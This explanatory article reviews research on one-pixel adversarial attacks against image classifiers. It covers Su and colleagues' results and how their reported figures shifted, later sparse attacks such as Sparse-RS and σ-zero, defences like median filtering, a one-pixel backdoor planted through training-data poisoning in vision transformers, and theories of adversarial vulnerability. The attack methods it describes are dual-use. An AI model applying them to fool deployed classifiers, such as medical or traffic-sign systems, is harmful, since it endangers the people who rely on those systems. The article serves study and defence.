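The Kaggle test set is an odd sample. It has 300,000 pictures, but the competition scores only 10,000 of them. The other 290,000 are there to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test set by hand, according to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. A random draw of 500 would include about 17 of the scored pictures. Su and colleagues saw duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures in the set, and some with a few random bad pixels already added. Kaggle has not released the procedure that produced these changes.

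They defended the choice by saying that pictures in practical use also contain unknown noise. That is a fair reason to test on noisy pictures, but filler designed to deter cheating doesn't represent the noise of any particular camera or application. The choice also makes it harder to isolate the effect of one pixel, because a classifier shown a rotated or damaged picture already faces a distribution shift, and its confidence may be low before the attacker changes anything.

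The first experiment also included pictures that the network had misclassified. Su and colleagues write that they used the network's own prediction as the true label. If the network had already labeled a cat as a dog, changing the label to any other class counted as a success, even if the new label was "cat". The result is therefore a rate of changed labels and not strictly a rate of induced errors. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified pictures, and *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* does the same.

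A rough calculation suggests that the misclassified pictures can't explain most of the gap. AllConv was 85.6% accurate, so it misclassified 14.4% of pictures. If it was about as accurate on the Kaggle pictures, and one pixel changed the label of every picture it had misclassified, then one pixel must also have changed the label of about 63% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 22.60% on the original test set. The calculation doesn't hold if AllConv was much less accurate on the Kaggle pictures, which is possible given their condition.

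Su and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the cleaner pictures. This is plausible, because a label assigned with low confidence takes a smaller disturbance to change. But the networks changed along with the pictures. The team retrained all three for the second experiment, removing a pooling layer from NiN and a normalisation step from AllConv.

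The confidences are even harder to compare because the targeted searches had different stopping rules. On the Kaggle pictures, a search continued until the wrong label's confidence passed 90% or the generations ran out, while on the original pictures it stopped as soon as the target label overtook the original label. The early stop partly explains the average confidence of 54% to 60% on the original pictures, and a longer search might have raised it.

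### How the headline changed

The paper went through several versions between October 2017 and its journal publication in 2019, and its main figures changed.

| When | CIFAR-10 success | Average confidence | ImageNet success | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, October 2017 | 73.8% | 98.7% | – | – |
| As a survey quoted it in December 2017 | 70.97% | 97.47% | – | – |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.22% | 5.52% |
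| Final version | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The last two CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the three networks, and the small drop between them comes from NiN, whose rate fell from 72.85% to 71.66%. The fall in confidence is more important: in the first version, the altered pictures seemed to give the network almost full confidence in a wrong answer, but by February 2018 the average confidence was about three-quarters.

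Su and colleagues also changed their description of the data. In February 2018, they called the pictures the "CIFAR-10 test dataset". In the final version, they identify them as the Kaggle set and add the experiment on the original test images. The final abstract still leads with 67.97% and mentions the original test set without giving the lower figures. They also kept a caption from the earlier version, which says that one pixel is enough to fool the network on "most of the natural images". That was true of the earlier rates, 72.85% and 63.53%, but the rates in the final version are 35.20% and 31.40%.

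Other details of the set-up are uncertain. The February version gives the stopping point for targeted attacks as 50% confidence instead of 90%, but the AllConv results are identical in both versions, so one of these figures is probably a mistake. The Kaggle success rates don't correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 500, which suggests that the sample size was slightly different. The untargeted rates on the original test set are better to quote, because neither problem affects them and they correspond to exactly 113, 176 and 157 pictures out of 500.

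Surveys helped to spread the superseded numbers. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) both give a success rate of 70.97% at 97.47% confidence. The figures were current then, but the success rate is two to three times as high as the one on the standard test set, and the confidence in the errors is also far higher.

### Three pixels, five pixels and random pixels

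Changing more pixels made the attack stronger. On AllConv, going from one pixel to three raised untargeted success on the Kaggle pictures from 68.71% to 86.53%, and targeted success from 19.82% to 40.57%. On NiN, going from one pixel to five raised untargeted success from 71.66% to 86.34%, and targeted success from 23.15% to 44.00%. The untargeted rates for three and five pixels are nearly equal, but they come from different networks, so they don't show that the extra two pixels made no difference. In the first version of the paper, the success rates were 73.8% for one pixel, 82.0% for three and 87.3% for five. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a companion study of few-pixel attacks, tuned the search and tried to make the changes less visible. Its success rates were between 61.28% and 78.24% on the same three network designs.

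To find out how much differential evolution contributed, Su and colleagues also changed random pixels to random colours and kept the most damaging result for each picture.

| Untargeted success on Kaggle pictures | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

Random search succeeded nearly three-quarters as often as differential evolution on AllConv, but only a quarter as often on VGG16. Su and colleagues concluded that pixels able to change the label are quite common in AllConv and Network in Network, but much rarer in VGG16. An attacker therefore hardly needs a sophisticated search on some networks.

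How surprising the result is depends on the number of random changes tried, which the paper reports inconsistently. It describes 100 random attempts per picture, but also says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. One hundred attempts would reach at most a tenth of the pixels, mostly with one colour each, while 80,000 would average 78 colours per pixel. The 80,000 figure also doesn't match the budget for differential evolution, which was up to about 40,000 evaluations for one search and 360,000 for the nine searches behind each untargeted result. Some of differential evolution's advantage may therefore come from more attempts. The comparison used only the Kaggle pictures, so it doesn't show how often a random pixel would work on the standard ones.

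### Which classes are easily confused?

The attack succeeded more often between some classes than others. Changing one pixel could often change a label from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile. Dogs and cats were also an especially vulnerable pair on the original test set. For most pairs, the attack worked about equally often in both directions. One exception on the original test set was that the attack often changed ship to airplane, but much less often airplane to ship.

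Su and colleagues suggest that such one-way confusions depend on the shape of the decision boundary and on how close each class's pictures lie to it. If ship pictures tend to lie near the boundary with airplanes, and airplane pictures lie farther from it, a small change will move only the ships across. On the Kaggle pictures, the exceptions differed between networks. With NiN, ships were easy to turn into other classes but the reverse was hard, while with AllConv the exception was deer. An attacker who didn't know which network was in use would have trouble exploiting these differences.

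In the most extreme case, changing one pixel in a picture of a dog could make AllConv label it as any of the other nine classes, each with a confidence near 100%. Su and colleagues present this case as rare.

### The ImageNet test

In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, Su and colleagues used 105 randomly chosen test images to attack AlexNet, a convolutional network that labelled 57.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. They ran only untargeted attacks, searching for a change that lowered the network's confidence in the correct label and stopping if it fell below 5%. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the images, or about 17 of them. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 24%.

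In the February 2018 version, the attack's success rate was 41.22% on 600 validation images. The later test used different images, converted them from JPEG to PNG to avoid compression errors, and resized them to 227 by 227 pixels by copying individual pixels instead of averaging neighbours. Su and colleagues warn that preprocessing can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success. The fall from 41% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, so the rate seems to depend heavily on such choices. The attacker changes the picture after resizing, so the altered pixel is one of the 51,529 that reach the network and may not correspond to a single pixel of the original photograph.

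These images have 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the search was still limited to about 40,000 queries, fewer than one per pixel position. A longer search would probably find more successes, so 16.04% is better read as a lower bound on AlexNet's vulnerability in this set-up.

The average confidence in the wrong label was low, at 22.91%, though enough to rank it first among 1,000 classes. Su and colleagues describe the attack as reducing AlexNet's output to a nearly uniform spread over the classes. That sentence is also carried over from the earlier version, where the average was 5.53%, and it fits the new figure poorly, since a uniform spread would give each class 0.1%. They attribute the low confidence to the goal of the search, which was to lower confidence in the correct label, not to raise it for any particular wrong one.

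### What the experiment establishes

The best-supported result comes from the original CIFAR-10 test set, where changing one pixel could make three undefended convolutional networks misclassify between a fifth and about a third of the pictures they had labelled correctly. These are minimum rates, because the search examined a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Su and colleagues expected that running the search for more generations or with a larger population would raise them. They also argued that the result is evidence against explaining adversarial examples purely as the accumulation of many tiny changes.

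A one-pixel change can be visible. On the Kaggle pictures, the attacks changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 on a scale from 0 to 255, about half the full range. This implies an average L2 size of at least 0.84, above the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, and an L-infinity size many times the usual 8/255. A brightly coloured dot in a 32-by-32 picture is often easy to spot once the picture is enlarged. The altered pictures still qualify as adversarial examples, because a person who notices the dot will label them correctly.

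Press coverage tended to leave out these limits. The BBC's *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* reported that one pixel could make a computer mistake a taxi for a dog, and that the work concerned "widely used" recognition systems. CIFAR-10 has no taxi class, only "automobile", and the researchers had trained the CIFAR-10 networks themselves on tiny pictures. The network designs were common, but the experiment didn't involve any commercial service. Sydney Business Insights, drawing on the BBC's report, went further, writing that the AI was wrong "in every instance tested". Even in the first version of the paper, the attack failed on more than a quarter of the pictures. The same article also conflated the one-pixel work with the 3D-printed turtle, whose whole surface carried the adversarial pattern. Hackaday's *one pixel attack fools neural networks* (2018) was more sceptical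 and directed readers to the qualifications in the paper.

In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) write that altering a single pixel can "reliably" mislead a classifier, with success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet. They don't mention that the first figure comes from the Kaggle CIFAR-10 pictures. They attribute the gap to ImageNet's larger inputs and richer features, but the original experiments also differed in the network, the number of classes and the number of queries per pixel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of picture size. They rated only four of the 32 one-pixel studies they reviewed as using highly diverse data, and they warn that the field's reliance on small datasets may exaggerate the danger in real use.

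## Does the one-pixel result hold for other networks and larger images?

One-pixel attacks also work on convolutional networks that Su and colleagues didn't test, but they succeed much less often on photographs of ordinary size. Very few studies have measured the success rate on newer designs such as vision transformers. Morshed and colleagues searched for one-pixel studies published between October 2017 and February 2026 and kept 32. Most of these test attacks on convolutional networks, usually with images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale handwritten digits. Only two come with complete code. Morshed and colleagues warn against using the published success rates to rank the attacks, because each team chose its own data, networks and search settings.

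### Larger pictures

In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used one method to attack 1,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures and 500 larger ImageNet pictures, all of which the networks had labelled correctly.

In the original search, the whole population of candidates tends to end up on one or two pixels. Zhao and colleagues wanted a map of all the vulnerable pixels, so they spread the candidates out by lowering the score of any candidate with close neighbours. On CIFAR-10, a candidate with one neighbour a single pixel away has its score divided by 1.75, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.40.

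| Network | Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | One-pixel success | Vulnerable pixels found per vulnerable picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.03% | 28.4% | 37.3 of 1,024 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 91.49% | 32.6% | 40.8 of 1,024 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 86.04% | 60.2% | 41.7 of 1,024 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 11.7% | 28.5 of 50,176 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 10.7% | 21.6 of 50,176 |

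The CIFAR-10 results broadly confirm the original ones, except for VGG16. It failed on 60.2% of pictures, about twice the 31.40% that Su and colleagues found for a network of the same design on the same test set. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and Zhao and colleagues got a similar rate, 58.4%, from ten runs of the original search. The way a network is trained therefore seems to matter a lot, and an attack success rate reported for VGG16 applies only to the trained copy that was tested.

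On ImageNet, the attack worked on only about one picture in nine. The rate was nearly the same for AlexNet and ResNet50, although their accuracy differed by 19 percentage points, so a more accurate network isn't necessarily more resistant. Out of thousands of targeted attempts, only four succeeded on AlexNet and 14 on ResNet50, all between paired classes such as tabby and Persian cat.

Part of the drop in success rate on ImageNet may be due to a less thorough search. On CIFAR-10, 200 candidates over 100 generations make about 20,000 queries, or 20 per pixel. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues used 800 candidates, which over the same number of generations would make 80,000 queries, or fewer than two per pixel. The ImageNet results therefore probably underestimate the attack's true success rate by more than the CIFAR-10 results do.

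### Vision transformers

None of the 32 studies measured whether splitting an image into patches protects a transformer from one-pixel changes. Morshed and colleagues suggest that it might, because the other pixels in a patch could dilute the effect of the changed one. They add that the lack of tests is not evidence that newer designs, including the CLIP-type encoders inside multimodal models, are either more or less robust. They are less careful in their chart of risks by field, which lists vision transformers among the networks that make natural photographs less vulnerable.

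The dilution argument is also weaker than it sounds. A standard vision transformer multiplies the 768 values of a 16-by-16 patch by stored weights to produce a vector. This step is linear, so changing one pixel shifts the vector by an amount that depends only on the change and that pixel's weights, not on the other 255 pixels. Experiments are needed to determine whether the later layers shrink or amplify the shift.

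*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports one-pixel attacks that work on any input to a vision transformer when the attacker has also poisoned its training data. The poisoning plants a weakness that a single pixel later triggers, so the result doesn't show how often a transformer trained on clean data would fail. The paper also finds that the network's sensitivity follows the pattern of its patches.

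A fair test would compare networks of similar size and training. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that transformers are more robust often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In the same survey, vision transformers scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, against 6.5% for comparable convolutional networks, but small shifts in the wave patterns that make up a picture fooled the transformers more easily.

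### Better ways to choose the pixels

Later attacks need far fewer queries, and most of them change more than one pixel. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search. It picks a fixed number of pixels at random and gives each an extreme colour, with red, green and blue either fully off or fully on, which leaves eight colours to try instead of nearly 17 million. At each step, it swaps some of the pixels for new ones and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. It swaps fewer pixels per step as the search goes on.

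When Sparse-RS could change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. With a version of PGD adapted to the same limit, the rates were 87.0% and 81.2%, even though PGD used the networks' weights.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, found a way to make gradients useful for choosing pixels. The L0 size jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, so it has no useful slope. They replaced the count with a smooth formula, in which a change of x to one colour value contributes

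x² / (x² + 0.001)

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. This lets the attack follow the slope towards fewer changes. On its own, this method would leave tiny changes all over the picture, so after each step the attack cancels every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the picture fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

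| Attack | Uses | May change | Target (ImageNet) | Pictures mislabelled | Queries per picture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, spread out | Confidences | 1 pixel | ResNet50 | 10.7% | About 80,000 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Sparse-RS | Confidences | 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.8% | At most 10,000 | Croce and colleagues |
| Sparse-RS | Confidences | 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 on average | Croce and colleagues |
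| Sparse-RS | Confidences | 100 colour values | ResNet-18 | 89.3% | 390 on average | Cinà and colleagues |
| σ-zero | Weights | 100 colour values | ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 190 on average | Cinà and colleagues |
| σ-zero | Weights | 24 colour values | ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 2,000 | Cinà and colleagues |

A pixel has three colour values, so 24 values could mean from eight to 24 pixels. The 95.8% and the three ResNet-18 figures also include pictures the network mislabelled before any attack. For a ResNet-50 that starts out 76% accurate, a final error of 95.8% means the attack fooled it on about 94% of the pictures it had right. For σ-zero, a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

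An attacker who can change only one pixel usually fails on an ordinary photograph, but changing 50 pixels in 50,000 nearly always works.

Other teams still changed only one pixel but tried to use fewer queries. In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) outlined a program that decides which pixel to try next, leaving some of its conditions blank. Their tool, OPPSLA, searches for conditions that make the program reach a successful pixel early. They report a success rate as good as the best earlier attacks with a tenth of the queries. Morshed and colleagues put the saving over differential evolution at only a factor of three. The journal version of *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* reports that the finished program also works on other classifiers. Earlier attacks had to start again for every network and image.

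### Where the vulnerable pixels lie

On small greyscale pictures, a computer can test every possible one-pixel change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with 255 alternative values, which gives about 200,000 changes, compared with 17 billion for a CIFAR-10 picture. Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, tested all of them on the 10,000 MNIST test images for three well-trained convolutional networks. One network had an ordinary error rate of 0.22%, and some one-pixel change altered its label on 2.16% of the images. Across the three networks, the one-pixel rate was three to ten times the ordinary error rate. Because every change was tested, these rates are exact, unlike those from evolutionary searches, and a digit that survives every change is proven safe from this attack.

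The vulnerable pixels clustered. Checking only every other row and column, a quarter of the pixels, would still have found 94.53% of the attacks. The successful colour values clustered too, and testing one value in five was enough to find 99.02% of the attacks. The two outermost rings of pixels make up about 27% of the image but contained only 3.9% of the attacks, which is unsurprising because the digits sit in the middle of a blank frame.

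In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su found similar clustering on CIFAR-10. They ran the ordinary attack on 5,000 pictures, and it succeeded on 59% with LeNet, an early, simple convolutional network, and on 33% with a ResNet. For each successful attack, they then made the same colour change at a different pixel without searching again.

| Where the change was made | LeNet | ResNet |
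|---|---|---|
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A pixel chosen at random | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A neighbouring pixel was thus about seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spot is a receptive field, the patch of the picture that feeds one unit of the network, rather than an individual pixel. Neighbouring pixels do share most of their receptive fields, but they also tend to belong to the same part of the same object, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

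The same study traced how a single change spreads through the ResNet. Vargas and Su ran the original and altered pictures through the network and subtracted one set of outputs from the other at every layer to make what they call a propagation map. Some spreading is inevitable with 3-by-3 filters, because one pixel affects a 3-by-3 area after the first layer, 5-by-5 after the second and 31-by-31 after the fifteenth, which is almost the whole of a CIFAR-10 picture. The strength of the effect was less predictable. In one successful attack, it grew until it was strong across more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

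Failed attacks often spread through the network much as successful ones did. In one picture of a cat, the disturbance had almost vanished by the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it spread as strongly as in the successful attack and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label didn't change. In a picture of an airplane, it also spread strongly, yet confidence fell by only one percentage point. On average, the 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones produced disturbances of nearly identical size at every layer. The main difference was that successful changes tended to be closer to the centre of the picture.

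A large disturbance is therefore not enough to change a label. The outcome probably depends on which features the disturbance alters and whether they count for or against the right answer. The maps record only the size of the differences, so we can't use them to test this.

### A medical example

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2021) attacked an IBM classifier that detects dividing cells in images of breast-tumour tissue. Pathologists count these cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The images were 64-by-64-pixel colour patches from the public TUPAC16 collection, of which 5,343 showed a dividing cell and 80,725 were normal. According to Morshed and colleagues, the attack used differential evolution to search for one pixel that would make the classifier miss a dividing cell, and it succeeded 91% of the time. The classifier's confidence that the cell was dividing fell from 0.96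 to 0.10. Yellow, white and black pixels were the most effective. Making the classifier mistake normal tissue for a dividing cell was harder.

Morshed and colleagues report the 91% figure twice, for different studies with different sample sizes, which makes it less reliable. Each patch also has only 4,096 pixels, so the result is weak evidence about large scans. One mislabelled patch does not necessarily make the diagnosis wrong, because the diagnosis depends on a count over many cells. An attacker would have to alter many patches in the hospital's digital files, and someone might well notice a bright yellow dot on stained tissue.

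### Resizing, compression and cameras

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker can edit the exact pixels that enter the network. In practice, software usually shrinks a photograph first, often by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging a picture from 896 by 896 pixels down to 224 by 224 merges each block of 16 pixels into one, so changing one original pixel from black to white brightens the merged pixel by only about 16 levels out of 255. The attacker would have to change all 16 pixels to get the full effect.

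Morshed and colleagues conclude that compression, resizing or noise removal can weaken or cancel a one-pixel change, and that the attack is more useful as a way to probe networks than as a practical threat. Their reasoning is sound, but they offer few measurements. Their main figure for JPEG compression, a 12.5% attack success rate at a low quality setting, is for the fast gradient sign method, not a one-pixel attack.

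Huang, Jiang and Xia (2023) tried a physical version of the attack on traffic signs. Morshed and colleagues report that it succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles between 0 and 45 degrees, and that changes in lighting and other conditions lowered the classifier's confidence by about 10%. In a physical attack, the area of the sign that one pixel covers depends on the camera's distance. If a sign 64 centimetres wide fills a 32-by-32 input, one pixel covers a 2-centimetre square, about the size of a small sticker. From further away, the same sticker would cover less than a pixel.

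### Filters and pixel restoration

A filter can easily remove a single wrong pixel. The commonly used median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of the 3-by-3 square around it. Suppose a pixel changed to 255 has neighbours of 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 and 97. The middle of the nine values is 94, so the filter replaces 255 with 94.

Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt compared several such defences in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), using the three network designs from the original CIFAR-10 experiments. Adding random noise to pictures before classifying them worked poorly. Morshed and colleagues report 49% accuracy for noise and 85% for training on a wider variety of altered pictures. Smoothing did best on a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes, scoring 0.982 out of 1.

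Other methods try to repair only the damaged area. Morshed and colleagues list these results:

| Defence | Data | Reported result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal on selected patches | CIFAR-10 | 98.6% of one-pixel attacks defeated | Can alter undamaged detail |
| Reconstruction of the original picture by optimisation | CIFAR-10, MNIST | 98.7% accuracy restored | A setting needs tuning by hand |
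| Detector trained to recognise normal tissue patches | TUPAC16 | 100% of attacks detected | False alarms on image flaws |

These numbers would be more informative if they came from adaptive attacks, but Morshed and colleagues report no such test for any of the nine defences they summarise. An attacker needs no extra skill to adapt a query-based attack to a filter, because the attacker submits pictures to the whole system and the search automatically favours changes that survive the filter.

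The median filter should hold up better than most defences against an informed attacker who can change only one pixel. That change can affect at most nine filtered values in each colour, and can move each only to the next value in rank order, which barely changes a smooth area. But at a sharp edge, where five of the nine values in the filter's window are dark and four are bright, changing one dark pixel to bright also turns the filtered value bright. An attacker who can change five pixels in the same window controls its median. Attacks like Sparse-RS already change 50 pixels, so a filter designed to remove single dots protects against only the weakest version of the threat.

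## Why do such small changes flip the label?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed the explanations published since 2013 and found no consensus. Each of the main explanations fits part of the evidence, and several could be true at once.

### Linearity: many tiny changes add up

Before 2014, researchers tended to blame adversarial examples on neural networks being highly non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear, so the many tiny changes made by the fast gradient sign method add up to a large effect. They called this "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to the faint signal that matches its weights, however strong the rest of the picture is. The theory also explains why softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, has adversarial examples.

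Su and colleagues objected that changing one pixel can be enough to flip the label. Whether this counts against linearity depends on how small a one-pixel change is. In successful attacks on Network in Network, each of the pixel's three colour values changed by 133 levels on average. The table compares a change of that size with the usual L-infinity limit. It uses the linear classifier from the earlier example, whose weights have a mean size of 0.05.

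| | One pixel, 133 levels per colour | Every value, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| L2 size | 0.90 | 1.74 |
| Sum of all changes, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1.6 | 96.4 |
| Shift in the linear classifier's score | 0.08 | 4.8 |

The one-pixel change has about half the L2 size of the change to the whole picture, so it is concentrated but not tiny. The attack shows that a label can flip without thousands of small contributions, but not that a tiny change to one pixel is enough.

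A purely linear account still has trouble explaining one-pixel attacks. A shift of 0.08 would flip only pictures with a confidence below about 0.52. An attacker can look for a pixel with unusually large weights, but even weights five times the average would flip only pictures with a confidence below 0.60. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often label test pictures with a confidence of 0.95 or more, according to Salvatore and colleagues, and flipping one of those would take weights about 38 times the average. A linear classifier also uses the same weights for every picture, so its most sensitive pixels would be in much the same place in each one. One-pixel success rates of 23% to 35% on standard test pictures therefore suggest that real networks respond much more unevenly than this simple model.

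*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible pictures into regions and the output is exactly linear within each one. The paper's method finds every point where a straight path crosses from one region into another. Pictures and their fast-gradient-sign versions lay in different regions, though the linear explanation, taken literally, requires them to lie in the same one. Paths in the attack direction also crossed more boundaries than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. That may be too strong, because a path can cross many regions with similar slopes and still be nearly straight.

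Salvatore and colleagues point out another difficulty, that attacks with many steps work much better than attacks with one. If the loss were nearly linear, recomputing the gradient would gain little. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear networks have not turned out to be more resistant. The idea that small effects add up describes well how a gradient attack gets much of its power, but it doesn't explain why training makes networks so sensitive to faint signals.

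### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks respond to faint patterns in images because those patterns help with classification. Training rewards accuracy, so a network can use a faint pattern that predicts "cat" just as it uses ears or a tail.

In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

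E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it helps the classifier label ordinary pictures but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class with a small change to the picture.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

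1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose the next class in the dataset's list as a target, so that the target for every cat was "deer" and the target for every dog was "frog".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 limit of 0.5, to make the network give the target label.
4. They stored the altered picture with the target label. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
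5. They trained a new network from scratch on this set alone.
6. They tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The perturbations added to get the label "deer" must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer. If they had been meaningless noise, the network could have learned only to call things that look like cats "deer", and it would have got almost every test picture wrong.

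| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target is the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad kinds of animal.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They changed randomly chosen pictures until an adversarially trained network responded to each one as it did to a given training picture. A new network given ordinary training on the changed pictures scored 85.4% on unaltered test pictures and 21.9% under an L2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0.0% for ordinary training on the original pictures. When they used an ordinary network to make the changes instead, accuracy under attack was again 0.0%. The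 training pictures therefore affect vulnerability, but the new network's accuracy under attack was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's 70.9%.

The theory also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

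The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the wrong-label experiment and got the same kind of result. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can learn useful things from data wrongly labelled through a model's ordinary mistakes, as well as from adversarial perturbations.

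Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. On the set with random targets it reached 23.5% accuracy, so leakage may explain a substantial part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) On the set with next-class targets it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result on that set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

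Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushed one network towards the target label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. At an L-infinity limit of 8/255, it fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and transferred to a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment with his examples, the new network labelled 2.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD examples.

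Nakkiran also showed that fragility can come from overfitting. He generated 10,000 pictures, each almost all black or almost all white, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a resistant network.

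In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs will not be enough while networks also rely on fragile features. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that use fragile features from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

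The wrong-label experiment is strong evidence that many standard attacks exploit real patterns in the data. The theory is weaker as a general explanation. Nakkiran considers its definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has features that meet it. The experiments also used perturbations spread over the whole image, so they don't show that changing a single pixel works by imitating a useful feature.

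### Geometry: almost everything is near a boundary

In another group of theories, the cause is the number of dimensions. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere and a strip a tenth of a radius wide below the equator cover about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same region leaves less than one part in seven million uncovered. Almost every point in the southern hemisphere is therefore close to the equator, and if the equator is a decision boundary, those points are close to a different label.

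In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on an artificial dataset of two spheres, one inside the other, to identify which sphere a point was on. Several networks classified nearly every random point correctly, yet most points were close to one that the network misclassified.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for pictures with values from 0 to 1. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. For a random picture from that class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it, or that an adversarial example lies within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

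1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, a measure of how tightly its pictures cluster. If the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures, U is 1. At ε = 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, at least 93% of its pictures are then mislabelled or vulnerable, whatever the classifier.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread, because nearly all random combinations of pixel values look like television static. Suppose a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values. U would then be at least 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. Two random pictures are typically only about 23 apart, so a guarantee at that distance is useless. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

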